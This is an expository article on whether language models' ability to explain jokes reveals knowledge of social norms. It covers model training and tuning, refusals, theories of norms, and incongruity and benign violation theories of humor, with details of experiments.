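# What Machine Humor Comprehension Reveals About Models' Grasp of Social Norms

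## Why jokes might show what a model knows about social norms

Machine humor comprehension is the study of whether computer programs can work out what makes a joke funny. The programs are now mostly language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers test them by having them explain jokes, pick the funniest of several lines or write new jokes. Jokes are relevant to the study of social norms because many of them depend on a social rule that the teller never mentions, and a listener who does not know the rule hears only an odd remark.

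Take an old American line: "Always borrow money from a pessimist. He never expects to be repaid." Versions of it go back to at least 1909, according to Barry Popik's *Always borrow money from a pessimist*, a short history of the saying. The unstated rule is that borrowers repay their loans. The advice breaches the rule, since the pessimist's only attraction as a lender is that one can keep his money. The breach seems harmless because the pessimist has already given the money up for lost, and because no real lender is out of pocket. Much depends on the word "expects". A pessimist does not expect repayment in the sense of predicting it, but he may still expect it in the sense of thinking that the borrower owes it to him, and the joke slides from one sense to the other. (It does not quite hold together, as Barry Popik points out: why would such a man lend at all?)

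Suppose a language model correctly explains that the speaker in this joke is recommending a sly way of not paying a debt. The explanation may show that the model knows people should repay their debts, even though nobody asked it about that, since it is hard to see how anyone could see why the advice is sly without knowing the rule. But the joke has been in print for over a century, and the model may have encountered it many times, perhaps with an explanation. The inference from the joke to the norm depends on several premises, and each of them could be false.

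Theories of humor give some reason to expect norms in jokes generally, not just this one. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on how computers write and explain jokes, lists incongruity theory and benign violation theory. Incongruity theory traces humor to a clash with what the hearer expected, and benign violation theory traces it to a breach that seems harmless.

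Jokes appeal to researchers because they bring in social norms indirectly. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) argues that humor forces models to draw on social assumptions that may stay hidden in more straightforward tasks. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) goes further, calling humor "a window into the worldview of the model itself".

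### Language models, tuning and refusals

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a continuation from among the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training consists of running the program over an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers so that the words that really came next receive higher probability. In symbols, for a passage of words w₁ to wₙ, training pushes up the sum

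log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each term is the logarithm of the probability of one word given all the words before it. Loakman and colleagues describe this goal as maximizing the log likelihood of a sequence.

If a language model has information about debts, it has it because the information helps with prediction, and nobody has to write in a rule. For example, after a sentence about a man who still has not returned his sister's five hundred dollars, "furious" is a better guess about the sister than "delighted". Enough guesses like this might add up to something like knowledge of a norm, or to a large stock of associations between words. Much of the dispute over joke tests is about how to tell the two apart.

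A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text and does not necessarily do what a user asks. Given a request to explain a joke, it may explain the joke, or it may write four more requests of the same kind. Developers turn a base model into a tuned model by training it further, usually in two stages. In instruction training, they give it many examples of requests with good responses, until it responds to new requests in the same way. Preference training then aims to improve the quality of the responses. People, or another model following written principles, compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. The developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate program to predict which answer the raters would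 choose, then use its scores as the reward in training the language model.

Most people use chat assistants that have been tuned on human ratings, which makes their behavior with jokes harder to interpret. Raters tend to reward answers that are useful, polite and safe, and many jokes are none of these. When a tuned model explains a crude joke in prim language, or writes a bland one, the cause may be the raters' preferences rather than a failure to learn from text. Fettach and colleagues note that the procedures for aligning models with human preferences may not target humor directly, so a model's preference for some jokes over others could be a by-product of training aimed at other things.

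The most obvious effect of tuning is refusal, a response that does not supply what the user asked for. Kim and colleagues requested jokes about various social groups and counted a reply as compliance if it contained the requested humor, even after a paragraph of warnings. They separated direct refusals, which typically contain only an apology, from those that offer an alternative, explicitly or implicitly. One sample prompt requests a joke in which a wealthy speaker stereotypes a poor person's intelligence. The model's reply describes such stereotyping as harmful and proposes a more inclusive joke.

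Scoring that reply as a failure to understand would be a mistake, because turning down the joke for the reason given requires some information about who is mocking whom and how people would react, which is information about a norm. It is less clear how much information the model needs, since a crude link between certain words and trouble could produce the same apology.

### What people do and what they approve of

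*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden" for its members in different situations. Norms are informal. Some, such as the rule against theft, also appear in law, but a norm can govern behavior without being written down. The entry's examples include how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. People enforce norms with small punishments such as a look, a criticism or gossip. Norms vary between cultures and, within a culture, between situations. Someone who knows the norm about paying what they owe also knows that forgetting to pay a friend back for a coffee is less serious than forgetting a month's rent.

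A social norm is a shared and mostly unwritten standard for how appropriate a behavior is in a given situation. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

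One littering experiment separated disapproval of a behavior from evidence of how common it is. The researchers left a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. They had covered the garage floor with litter at some times and cleaned it at others. On the littered floor, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but the evidence about how other people behaved there differed. A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, which FORRT's *Social Norms* summarizes, again found that the state of the surroundings affected littering.

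A habit can also be nearly universal without being a norm in the injunctive sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do whether or not they thought others did. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, following a social norm instead depends on expecting that other people will behave a certain way and that they think one ought to. The pessimist's "expects" relies on much the same two kinds of expectation. A norm can even persist while hardly anyone acts on it. The entry recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, hunter-gatherers who hunted alone during a famine so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have counted few acts of sharing, but the hunters' efforts to avoid having to share make sense only if they still recognized a duty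 to do so.

People also misjudge each other's standards. The same entry describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would be. So people can know what they themselves approve of and still be wrong about what their group approves of.

The joke about the pessimist depends on an injunctive norm, that people disapprove of borrowers who don't repay. It would still work, perhaps better, if half of all borrowers defaulted, but it would fail if nobody minded. A model that had learned only how often people repay loans would not know about this disapproval. This is a real possibility for a model trained on text, because text mixes reports of what people do with praise and blame for doing it, and how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how common it is or whether people approve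 of it. For example, people probably write more about loans that ended friendships than about loans that borrowers repaid without trouble.

### Comprehension, preference and production

"Sense of humor" covers at least three abilities, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. Joke comprehension is identifying what is meant to make a joke funny. A person or a model can show it by explaining the joke or matching it to the picture or situation it belongs to. Humor preference is judging which of two lines is funnier, and people who understand both may still disagree. Joke production is writing new jokes.

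In one of the twenty jokes that Heintz, Forabosco and colleagues (2023) gave to Italian adults in *Humor comprehension and appreciation*, a lawyer asks the judge to go easy on the defendant, a poor orphan, who is on trial for murdering his parents. To understand the joke, a listener must know that orphans deserve sympathy and that nobody may claim sympathy for a loss he caused himself. A listener who has just buried a parent could explain this exactly without being amused, and many listeners who do laugh could not have written the joke.

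Psychologists have found the same separation under more controlled conditions. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?*, asked 172 Chinese students to write about either a moral deed they had recently done or what they did the day before, and then to read twenty jokes. The two groups reported understanding the jokes about equally well, but those who had written about a moral deed found the jokes without moral violations funnier, rating them 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.00 in the other group.

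Being good at making jokes can even go along with enjoying other people's jokes less. Moran, Rain and colleagues (2014), in *Do I amuse you?*, showed 159 people cartoons from *The New Yorker*. The participants rated the published captions on half of the cartoons and wrote their own for the other half, which independent judges then scored. Those who wrote funnier captions tended to be less amused by the published ones, with a correlation of −0.37.

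The abilities are partly related. Moran and colleagues treat comprehension as a precondition for finding a joke funny, and they cite earlier studies, one with only 18 adults, in which people who understood jokes better also produced better ones. Testing comprehension can also affect funniness ratings, which fell when Heintz and colleagues had people do a comprehension task before rating the jokes. Asking for an explanation and a rating in one sitting may therefore lower the rating.

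Tests of language models have the same problem. Many use *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) objects that benchmarks built on the contest measure both whether a model understands a caption and whether it shares a particular audience's taste. It introduces HumorBench, which tests only understanding. Some joke-writing systems separate producing jokes from judging which ones audiences will prefer. The system in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a shared task on humor generation, generates a varied set of candidate jokes, then selects among them with a separate model of audience preferences.

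Fettach and colleagues measure models' preferences in humor. Their models play *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which a player fills the blank in a prompt with the funniest of ten cards, and the score is how often a model picks the same card as a human player. A model could understand all ten cards and every taboo they break, and still choose a different card from the human player. Kim and colleagues test whether a model will write a joke for a given speaker, what intention it attributes to someone who tells one, and how much harm it predicts. These responses are more closely related to norms than a choice of card is, but a model can also base them on the identities of the people involved, without understanding how the joke works.

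## Incongruity: jokes as broken expectations

Incongruity theory holds that humor comes from a clash with what the hearer expected. The idea goes back to at least 1759, but writers have rarely defined incongruity precisely, as Ritchie (1999) complains in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*. In the 1970s, several psychologists added a second requirement, resolution, which means that the listener has to find a way to make sense of the odd ending.

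### From setup to punchline

The psychologist Jerry Suls published the best-known version of incongruity theory, a two-stage model, in 1972. In one of his examples, a man called O'Riley is on trial for armed robbery. The jury finds him not guilty. "Wonderful," says O'Riley, "does that mean I can keep the money?"

On Suls's account, the listener first forms a picture of the situation from the setup (a trial that has ended well for the defendant) and uses it to predict what comes next. Suls thinks the listener expects O'Riley to ask whether he can go now. His question about the money doesn't match that prediction, and the story ends without explaining it. In the second stage, the listener looks for a "cognitive rule" from which the ending follows. Suls defines such a rule broadly, as "a logical proposition, a definition, or a fact of experience". Here the rule is that the person with the stolen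 money is probably the robber, so O'Riley has just confessed in front of the jury that cleared him. The listener laughs if they find the rule and is puzzled if they don't.

Ritchie doubts the first stage, because nothing shows that listeners predict that particular question rather than, say, "Thank you". He distinguishes a clash with the continuation the listener predicted from a clash with the obvious interpretation of what came before. Whatever the listener expected O'Riley to say next, his question clashes with the obvious interpretation that the jury has freed an innocent man.

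The linguist Victor Raskin described the clash in terms of scripts, which are bundles of knowledge about familiar situations such as visiting a doctor. The main hypothesis of his *Semantic Theory of Humor* (1985) is that a text is a joke if it fits, at least in part, two opposite scripts. According to Krikmann's *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour* (2006), the opposition may be between the actual and the non-actual, the normal and the abnormal, or the possible and the impossible. The O'Riley story fits one script in which a court clears an innocent man and another in which a robber gets away with robbery.

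In Raskin's favorite example, a patient asks in a bronchial whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in. Whispering suits both a sick man and a lover, but Krikmann points out that Raskin's rules for combining word meanings lead only to the conclusion that the wife has misunderstood what the patient wants. To switch to the lover script, a reader needs knowledge of the world, for instance that people conduct affairs while their spouses are out, and the theory offers no real procedure for finding the relevant knowledge. Information about norms could help the reader make the switch, though nothing in the theory requires it.

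In 1991 Salvatore Attardo and Raskin expanded the script theory into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes a joke by six "knowledge resources". For the O'Riley joke they would be roughly these:

- Script opposition: innocent against guilty.
- Logical mechanism (the twisted reasoning that connects the scripts): O'Riley's assumption that a verdict on the charge also settles who gets the money.
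- Situation: a courtroom.
- Target: O'Riley himself and, as Martin notes in *The Psychology of Humor* (2007), the stereotype of the Irish as slow-witted.
- Narrative strategy: a short anecdote that ends in a line of dialogue.
- Language: the exact wording.

Attardo later suggested that the logical mechanism is the same thing as the resolution. The list does not include social norms, but a norm can be part of a script, like any other fact.

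### Surprise as a number

The probabilities that language models give to words make part of this measurable. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, averaged it over whole punchlines, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For a setup x and a punchline y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the average surprisal is

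S(x, y) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the last three words of O'Riley's question, "Does that mean I can keep it?", probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 0.69, 3.91 and 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which average about 2.0. If he had asked "Does that mean I can go now?", and the last three words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the average would be about 0.77. Most of the difference comes from "keep".

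The second measure is entropy, which captures how unsure the model is before it sees each word:

U(x, y) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w P(w | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) log P(w | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where the inner sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. If a model splits its probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 among three words, the entropy at that position is 1.04 nats. If it gives one word 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.11. Xie and colleagues reasoned that a setup compatible with two scripts should leave a model less certain about how the text will go on.

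In a test on 3,052 short texts, half of them jokes, the jokes tended to have higher surprisal and higher entropy, but the overlap was large. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A classifier that used only surprisal was right 55.7% of the time, one that used only entropy 57.4%, and one that used both 58.3%. Subject matter was a much better predictor in this collection. A classifier that used only the words' general meanings reached 82.3%, and adding both measures raised that to 83.7%.

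GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and a better model would give better estimates. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, applied the same two formulas to newer models and found that for some of them, harmful punchlines were the more expected ones. Using a richer set of features did not make the approach work well either. De Marez, Winters and Rigouts Terryn (2024), in *THInC*, built a separate joke detector for each of several humor theories. The incongruity detector had an F1 score of 0.796, where F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are jokes with the share of jokes that the detector flags, and 1 is perfect. About 62% of the texts were jokes, so a program that called everything a joke would have scored about 0.76. A language model trained on the task with no theory built in scored 0.943. The incongruity detector's weak result is partly due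 to its features, which were loose stand-ins for the theory. One of them, for example, treated a sudden burst of anger in the text as a sign of incongruity.

Evidence from editing gives the theory more support. *Dark & Stormy*, a 2025 study of deliberately bad opening sentences for novels, cites earlier work in which replacing improbable words with more predictable ones could remove the humor from a text. Many jokes may therefore need surprise, even if plenty of other texts have it too.

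Surprisal also leaves out resolution, and research on puns has tried to fill that gap. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) describes a measure of ambiguity based on the entropy over a sentence's two possible meanings. The entropy is 0.69 nats when the meanings are equally likely and 0.20 when one has 95% of the probability, so it comes close to measuring whether a text fits two scripts. *Pun Generation with Surprise* (He, Peng and Liang, 2019) compares the pun word with the ordinary word it replaces, first in the immediate context and then in the wider one. For example, a glazier who comes to check a cracked hospital window tells a patient in a body cast, "I've come to feel your pane." Right after "feel your", "pane" is much less likely than "pain", but the mention of the glazier and the window makes it less surprising. A large local surprise that shrinks in the wider context is a rough numerical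 version of incongruity followed by resolution.

None of these measures predicts well how funny people will find a joke. In *Jokes Aside*, De Ponte (2026) tried to predict ratings of jokes in the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z" from how closely the three parts were related in meaning. The best model was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an earlier system. Jokes whose two meanings worked about equally well tended to get higher ratings, and De Ponte suggests that this balance may be necessary for humor but not sufficient. *Timing is Everything* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 828 Chinese stand-up performances and found that the largest jump in meaning between consecutive sentences correlated only weakly with audience votes (0.10), while the average length of the comedian's pauses correlated more strongly (0.36). But ratings and votes measure preference, so a theory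 of what people must understand in a joke could be right even if it predicted ratings and votes badly.

### A rubber band, an old joke and a photon

Plenty of surprising things aren't funny, such as a car hitting someone on the sidewalk. Incongruity-resolution theorists say this is because such events offer nothing to resolve. An experiment that Martin describes gives them some support. In 1974 Thomas Shultz and a colleague gave schoolchildren a joke in which a mother calls the doctor because her baby has swallowed a fountain pen. The doctor promises to come and asks what she is doing in the meantime. "Using a pencil," she says. In one altered version the baby had swallowed a rubber band, so the pencil was still unexpected but no longer made sense. In another the mother replied that they didn't know what to do, which removed the surprise. Children from third grade on ranked the original funniest,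 then the rubber-band version, then the unsurprising one. Critics objected that swapping the pen for a rubber band may change the incongruity as well as the resolution.

The rubber band is a problem for surprisal as a measure. A language model would probably give "pencil" a lower probability after a rubber band than after a pen, so the spoiled joke would score as more surprising than the original.

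Adding resolution doesn't fully explain what makes a joke funny either. Ritchie observes that nearly all the steps in these models fit an ordinary misunderstanding equally well. Someone who waits outside a bank while a friend waits on the riverbank has an expectation broken and eventually learns why, but may not be amused.

Familiar jokes raise a different problem. A model that has memorized the line about borrowing from a pessimist will give its ending a high probability, and so a low surprisal, yet people who know the line can still enjoy it. Predictable punchlines may even be funnier. In another 1974 study, Pollio and Mers stopped recordings of Bill Cosby and Phyllis Diller just before the punchlines and asked listeners to write down what they expected next. The closer the guesses were to the real punchline, the more a separate group laughed at it. More recent work by Drew Gorenz and Norbert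 Schwarz, covered in PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process*, suggests the same, though its participants were mostly young American students.

These findings count against the claim, which Suls and Shultz both accepted, that a joke is funnier the more it surprises. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that a joke contains an incongruity. O'Riley's question still doesn't fit the picture of an innocent man, even for someone who has heard it fifty times, so low surprisal is poor evidence that a joke lacks incongruity.

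Some jokes involve no social rule. De Ponte gives the example of a photon that didn't check a bag at the airport because it was "traveling light". Getting the joke requires knowing two meanings of "light" and that photons are particles of light. Nobody in the joke does anything people would disapprove of, so a model that explained it perfectly would show some knowledge of physics and idiom, but none of norms.

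Ritchie distinguishes absurdity from taboo. A traveling photon is an absurdity because it breaks everyday logic, while a joke about sex or the lavatory breaks a taboo, a rule about what people may openly discuss. Writers on humor have often used "incongruity" for both.

### What rarely happens and what should not happen

The word "expectation" has two meanings that matter here. A statistical expectation is a prediction about what is likely to happen, and people are surprised when it turns out wrong. A normative expectation is a standard that people hold each other to, and they disapprove when someone breaks it.

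Surprisal cannot distinguish a norm violation from an event that is merely unlikely. Suppose a story about a funeral ends with a mourner either sneezing eleven times or asking the widow for her phone number, and a model gives each ending a probability of one in a thousand. Both endings have a surprisal of 6.9 nats, although only the mourner who asks for the number has done something wrong. Norm violations can also be predictable. People routinely tick a box to declare that they have read the terms and conditions when they haven't, so a sentence reporting this lie would have low surprisal. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, since it only estimates more accurately how likely the words are.

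A model's probabilities may also reflect some approval as well as frequency. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For daily hours of television, the answers averaged 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, so the first number was slightly on the ideal side of the average. The same was true in 24 of 36 categories. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 often gave a number near 3 whatever the question (3.7 for calories in a day), and its ideal was usually lower than its average.

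Their second experiment is more convincing. They made up a hobby, "glubbing", and gave GPT-4 the hours that a hundred people spent on it, with a grade for each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous answer shifted toward the hours with better grades. If word probabilities shift in the same way, surprisal blends what is common with what people approve of, and a surprisal value alone doesn't show how much each contributes. GPT-4 is a tuned model, so the blend may be different in a base model.

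### Getting jokes without using norms

If incongruity theory is right, understanding a joke need not involve norms at all. Puns are the easy case for this view. A better one comes from the Swedish psychologist Göran Nerhardt, whose experiments Martin recounts. Participants compared a series of similar weights of around 500 grams and then picked up one that looked the same but weighed 50 grams or 3 kilograms. They often smiled or laughed, and did so more when the discrepancy was larger. There is no norm about how heavy a laboratory weight should be, only a prediction based on the previous ones. (The effect did depend on mood: when Nerhardt first tried it with suitcases at a railroad station, the passengers didn't laugh.)

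A defender of the view can extend it to jokes full of social content. Suls and his colleagues argued that sexual or aggressive material in a joke mainly supplies the information needed to resolve it. Attardo and Raskin added that a listener only has to know that a stereotype exists, not believe it. In a 1972 experiment, people who had just looked at violent photographs rated aggressive cartoons as funnier, and people who had looked at photographs of cars preferred cartoons about cars. Since cars presumably arouse no forbidden urge, the researchers concluded that having the topic in mind was enough to explain the effect. But in a 1985 study, students preferred jokes on taboo subjects to jokes about exams even in the middle of an exam, when exams were very much on their minds. That result concerns enjoyment, so the claim about comprehension could still be true.

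The O'Riley joke can be explained this way too. An observer who had learned about trials only from court statistics would know that convicted robbers usually lose the money and go to prison, that defendants therefore hide what they did, and that O'Riley has just revealed it. The observer wouldn't need to know that people think robbery is wrong. The pessimist joke works similarly, because lenders who expect repayment chase their borrowers and this one won't. A model could explain either joke from statistical expectations alone, and many graders would probably accept the explanation.

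Such an explanation leaves out that O'Riley and the borrower are getting away with something. One reply is that disapproval is also predictable, for example the anger of the sister who is still waiting for her five hundred dollars. A model that predicts disapproval has a statistical expectation about a normative expectation, which is at least information about a norm. But a model can explain the joke without that information, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the model used it.

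## Benign violation: jokes as breaches that seem safe

According to benign violation theory, breaking a rule is part of what makes a joke funny. On this view, the O'Riley joke amuses people because a robber is keeping stolen money, which is wrong, and because nobody who hears the joke has lost any money.

*Benign Violation Theory*, from the University of Colorado's Humor Research Lab, states that humor occurs when, and only when, a situation is a violation, the situation is benign, and a person perceives both at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens someone's beliefs about how the world should be, and it is benign if it also seems safe or acceptable. Tickling fits because it is a harmless attack. It stops being funny if the attack stops, since nothing is wrong any more, or if it gets too rough. Similarly, a joke can fail by being too tame or too risqué.

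### From Veatch to McGraw and Warren

The linguist Tom Veatch proposed the original version in *Humor is Affective Absurdity* (1998), the core of a longer paper called *A Theory of Humor*. He labels the conditions V, N and simultaneity:

- V: the perceiver sees the situation as violating something they care about, a commitment to how things ought to be.
- N: the perceiver also sees the situation as normal, and this view predominates.
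- Simultaneity: both views are in the perceiver's mind at the same instant.

Veatch summarizes humor as emotional pain that doesn't hurt. If the two views come one after the other, the result is relief or dismay. Surprise matters only because it is a good way to bring both views to mind at once. Veatch also states what would refute his theory. A single funny case that lacks one of the three conditions would show that the condition isn't necessary, and a single unfunny case that meets all three would show that they aren't sufficient.

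In *The three-level scale and its consequences*, a section of the same paper, Veatch argues that people react differently to the same joke because they differ in how strongly they are committed to the norm it breaks. For example, a joke about a vicar who rushes a funeral to catch the start of a football match might get three reactions. Someone who attaches no importance to funerals sees nothing wrong and misses the point. Someone who thinks funerals deserve respect, but doesn't feel too strongly about it, sees the breach, can let it pass, and laughs. A recent widow may see the breach so vividly that she can't also see the situation as fine, and she takes offense. A listener who doesn't find a joke funny may therefore have missed the breach or seen it too vividly to laugh. The reaction depends on how strongly the listener sees the situation as wrong relative to how strongly they see it as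 fine, so even a serious breach can amuse people if the joke is good enough or they trust the person telling it.

In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) tested these ideas in experiments. They chose moral violations because psychologists generally held that these produce only negative emotions, especially disgust, so laughter would be a striking result. They also proposed three ways a violation can come to seem benign: another norm permits the behavior, the observer is only weakly committed to the norm it breaks, or the violation feels distant.

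Warren and McGraw's later encyclopedia entry, *Appreciation of Humor* (2014), adds that something unusual is a violation only if it departs from the norm in a negative way. The theory therefore relies on expectations about how things should be rather than how they usually are.

### Ashes, a kitten and a raffled Hummer

In the first of the 2010 experiments, 66 people on a university campus read four pairs of short scenarios. In each pair, one scenario described a breach and the other was a control that differed by only a few words. After each scenario, participants said whether the behavior was morally wrong and whether the scenario had made them laugh.

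| Breach | Control | Called the breach wrong | Laughed at the breach | Laughed at the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A son whose late father told him to do whatever he wished with his remains snorts the ashes | He buries them | 82% | 38% | 5% |
| A daughter sells her virginity on eBay to help pay the family's debts | She sells her jewelry | 78% | 45% | 2% |
| The bride's mother pockets the tips at a wedding bar | She adds ten dollars | 94% | 32% | 3% |
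| A pork brand hires a rabbi as its spokesperson | It hires a farmer | 21% | 62% | 12% |

On average, 44% of participants laughed at the breaches and 5% at the controls. The rabbi fits the theory less well than the other three. He got the most laughs, but only 12% of participants both laughed and called the hiring wrong, so about four in five of those who laughed saw nothing immoral in it. They may have sensed that something was amiss without thinking it immoral, but the question didn't measure that.

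The second experiment replaced self-reported laughter with observation. Each of 73 people read one version of the story about the ashes while a research assistant, who didn't know which version it was, watched for smiles and laughter. The assistant saw signs of amusement in 32% of those who read about the snorting and 8% of those who read about the burial. Participants then said whether they could interpret the behavior as wrong and whether they could interpret it as not wrong. Of those who could do both, 44% had shown amusement, compared with 13% of the rest.

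The other three experiments each tested one route to "benign".

A breach can also seem benign because another norm permits it. The son who snorts his father's ashes breaks a norm of respect for the dead, but arguably follows another norm because his father told him to do as he wished. To test this explanation, McGraw and Warren gave 36 students a story in which a man rubs his genitals on his pet kitten. In one version the kitten purrs and seems to enjoy it, so a norm against causing harm doesn't condemn the act. In the other version the kitten whines. The purring version amused 61% of its readers, and the whining version 28%. In each group, 72% called the behavior wrong and 94% were disgusted, so the kitten's apparent enjoyment did not reduce disapproval. Each group had only about eighteen people, so the difference in amusement amounts to six people.

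A breach may seem safer to people who are only weakly committed to the norm it breaks. Eighty students read about either a church or a credit union raffling off a Hummer, a large and expensive SUV, to attract members. The church's raffle disgusted churchgoers and others about equally (65% and 69%), but it amused 62% of the churchgoers and 92% of the others. Only 39 students read the church version, and churchgoers may differ from other students in ways other than their commitment to the dignity of churches.

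A breach can seem safe when it feels distant, either because it happened long ago, far away or to a stranger, or because it seems unreal. McGraw gives an example in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Think Immoral Behavior Is Funny* (2010). He laughed when he first heard about a chain-smoking toddler in Indonesia because it sounded unbelievable, but he could no longer laugh after seeing the video. In the experiment, 73 students first plotted two points on a grid, either about 16 or about 4 centimeters apart, a task meant to make them feel distant or close. They then read about a man who either marinates a supermarket chicken or has sex with it before cooking and eating it. The sexual version amused 73% of those who had plotted distant points and 39% of those who had plotted close ones, while disgust was nearly the same (86% and 83%). This result needs outside support more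 than the others do, because the effect is large for such a slight prompt and only 40 students read the sexual version.

*You Must Be Joking!* (Kant and Norman, 2019) describes later work on how time affects humor, which gives the theory some support. Being hit by a car makes better material for a joke five years later than the day after, while a stubbed toe can be funny the next day but not five years later. The theory explains both, because distance makes a severe violation seem safe but makes a mild one hardly seem like a violation.

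In all three experiments on the ways a violation can seem benign, people who were amused were usually disgusted too. More than half of those who read about the purring kitten felt both. People who laugh at a breach may therefore still disapprove of it, and a joke can depend on a norm that its audience still holds.

### Violation against surprise

Benign violation theory competes with incongruity theory, but the two overlap, and Warren and McGraw present their theory as a revision of incongruity theory. In *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not* (2016), they found at least four meanings of "incongruity" in the literature: surprise, the juxtaposition of things that don't go together, atypicality, and violation. They argue that none of these is enough for humor. Warren gives an example in *Humor is more (and less) than incongruity*. Putting a web browser in a phone was an odd combination,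 but people found it useful rather than funny.

The 2016 paper reports six studies with more than 1,200 participants in total, most of them undergraduates. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Hey! What Are You Laughing At?* (2016) describes the last study, which compared violation and surprise as explanations of humor. Each participant sat across from an actor posing as another participant. During a language exercise, the actor tossed candy at them, either without a word or after apologizing for the interruption and explaining that "in a few seconds I need to toss this candy at you." Participants found the announced toss funnier, though it was less surprising. This fits the idea that the explanation made a small act of rudeness easier to accept.

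The warning removed surprise, but it was also strange in itself, since nobody needs to toss candy at a stranger. An incongruity theorist could argue that its politeness clashed with the silliness of the act. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that more surprise means more humor, but weaker evidence that the violation caused the humor.

Warren, Barsky and McGraw (2021), in *What Makes Things Funny?*, reviewed the evidence on five ingredients that recur in more than twenty theories of humor. They concluded that simultaneity, violation and benign appraisal help distinguish what is funny from what isn't, and that surprise and a feeling of superiority do not. In play, for example, apes and humans laugh more when being chased or tickled than when chasing or tickling, the opposite of what superiority would predict. Sports bloopers are funnier than sports highlights whether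 or not people expect them. Two of the three reviewers developed benign violation theory, which the review found best supported, but in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the three wrote only that a violation "might be" necessary.

### Must something be wrong?

Earleywine and Mankoff tested that point directly in *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?* They gave 487 undergraduates the four breaches from the first 2010 experiment and four jokes that seemed likely to be funny without being wrong. The students rated each text from 0 to 3 on how funny it was, how "wrong", and how "not wrong or okay".

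The text rated funniest was a pun about an atom that thinks it has lost an electron. Another atom asks whether it is sure, and it replies, "Yes, I'm positive!" The pun averaged 1.49 for funniness and 0.07 for wrongness, while the text about the snorted ashes averaged 0.45 for funniness and 2.41 for wrongness. The 461 students who saw nothing wrong with the pun rated its funniness 1.51, compared with an average of 0.64 for the four breaches. Two of the other three jokes were also rated funnier than the breaches by students who saw nothing wrong with them.

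The same data support the other half of the theory. For all four breaches, students who gave some weight to both "wrong" and "not wrong" found the text funnier than other students did. For the ashes, their average rating was 0.95, compared with 0.30 for the others. Earleywine and Mankoff conclude that a benign violation is sufficient for humor but not necessary. An average of 0.95 on a scale that runs to 3 is weak support for "sufficient".

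A defender of the theory can reply that the students were not rating violations in the theory's sense. Nobody told them what "wrong" meant, and they rated the puns alongside an item about a man snorting his father's ashes, which Earleywine and Mankoff concede probably made everything else look innocent. Earleywine and Mankoff's counts also imply that about 115 students gave the atom joke zero for both "wrong" and "not wrong or okay". Those students may well have thought the question made no sense for a pun.

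Another of the jokes shows how a rating can miss a norm. A passenger asks an airline clerk to send one of his bags to New York, one to Los Angeles and one to Miami. She says they can't do that, and he replies, "Why not? You did it last week!" The joke averaged only 0.33 for wrongness, yet it makes no sense unless you know that airlines ought to deliver bags to their owners' destinations. The students presumably used that knowledge to get the joke without thinking of it as "wrong". So a low wrongness rating doesn't show that a joke works without a norm, though this argument is much weaker for the atom joke.

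### Harmless breaches that nobody laughs at

The claim of sufficiency has counterexamples too. Someone who crosses an empty street against the light knows they are breaking a rule and harming no one, but rarely laughs. *Play-mirth theory* (Hatzithomas, 2024) collects other researchers' objections before proposing a rival theory, in which humor is a sudden shift from seeing something as serious to seeing it as playful. One objection draws on the psychologist Paul Rozin's work on "benign masochism", the enjoyment of experiences such as sadness that feel bad but do no harm. Many of these seem to be benign violations, but people don't find them funny. Raskin, whose script theory is another rival, also argues that benign violations are neither necessary nor sufficient for humor.

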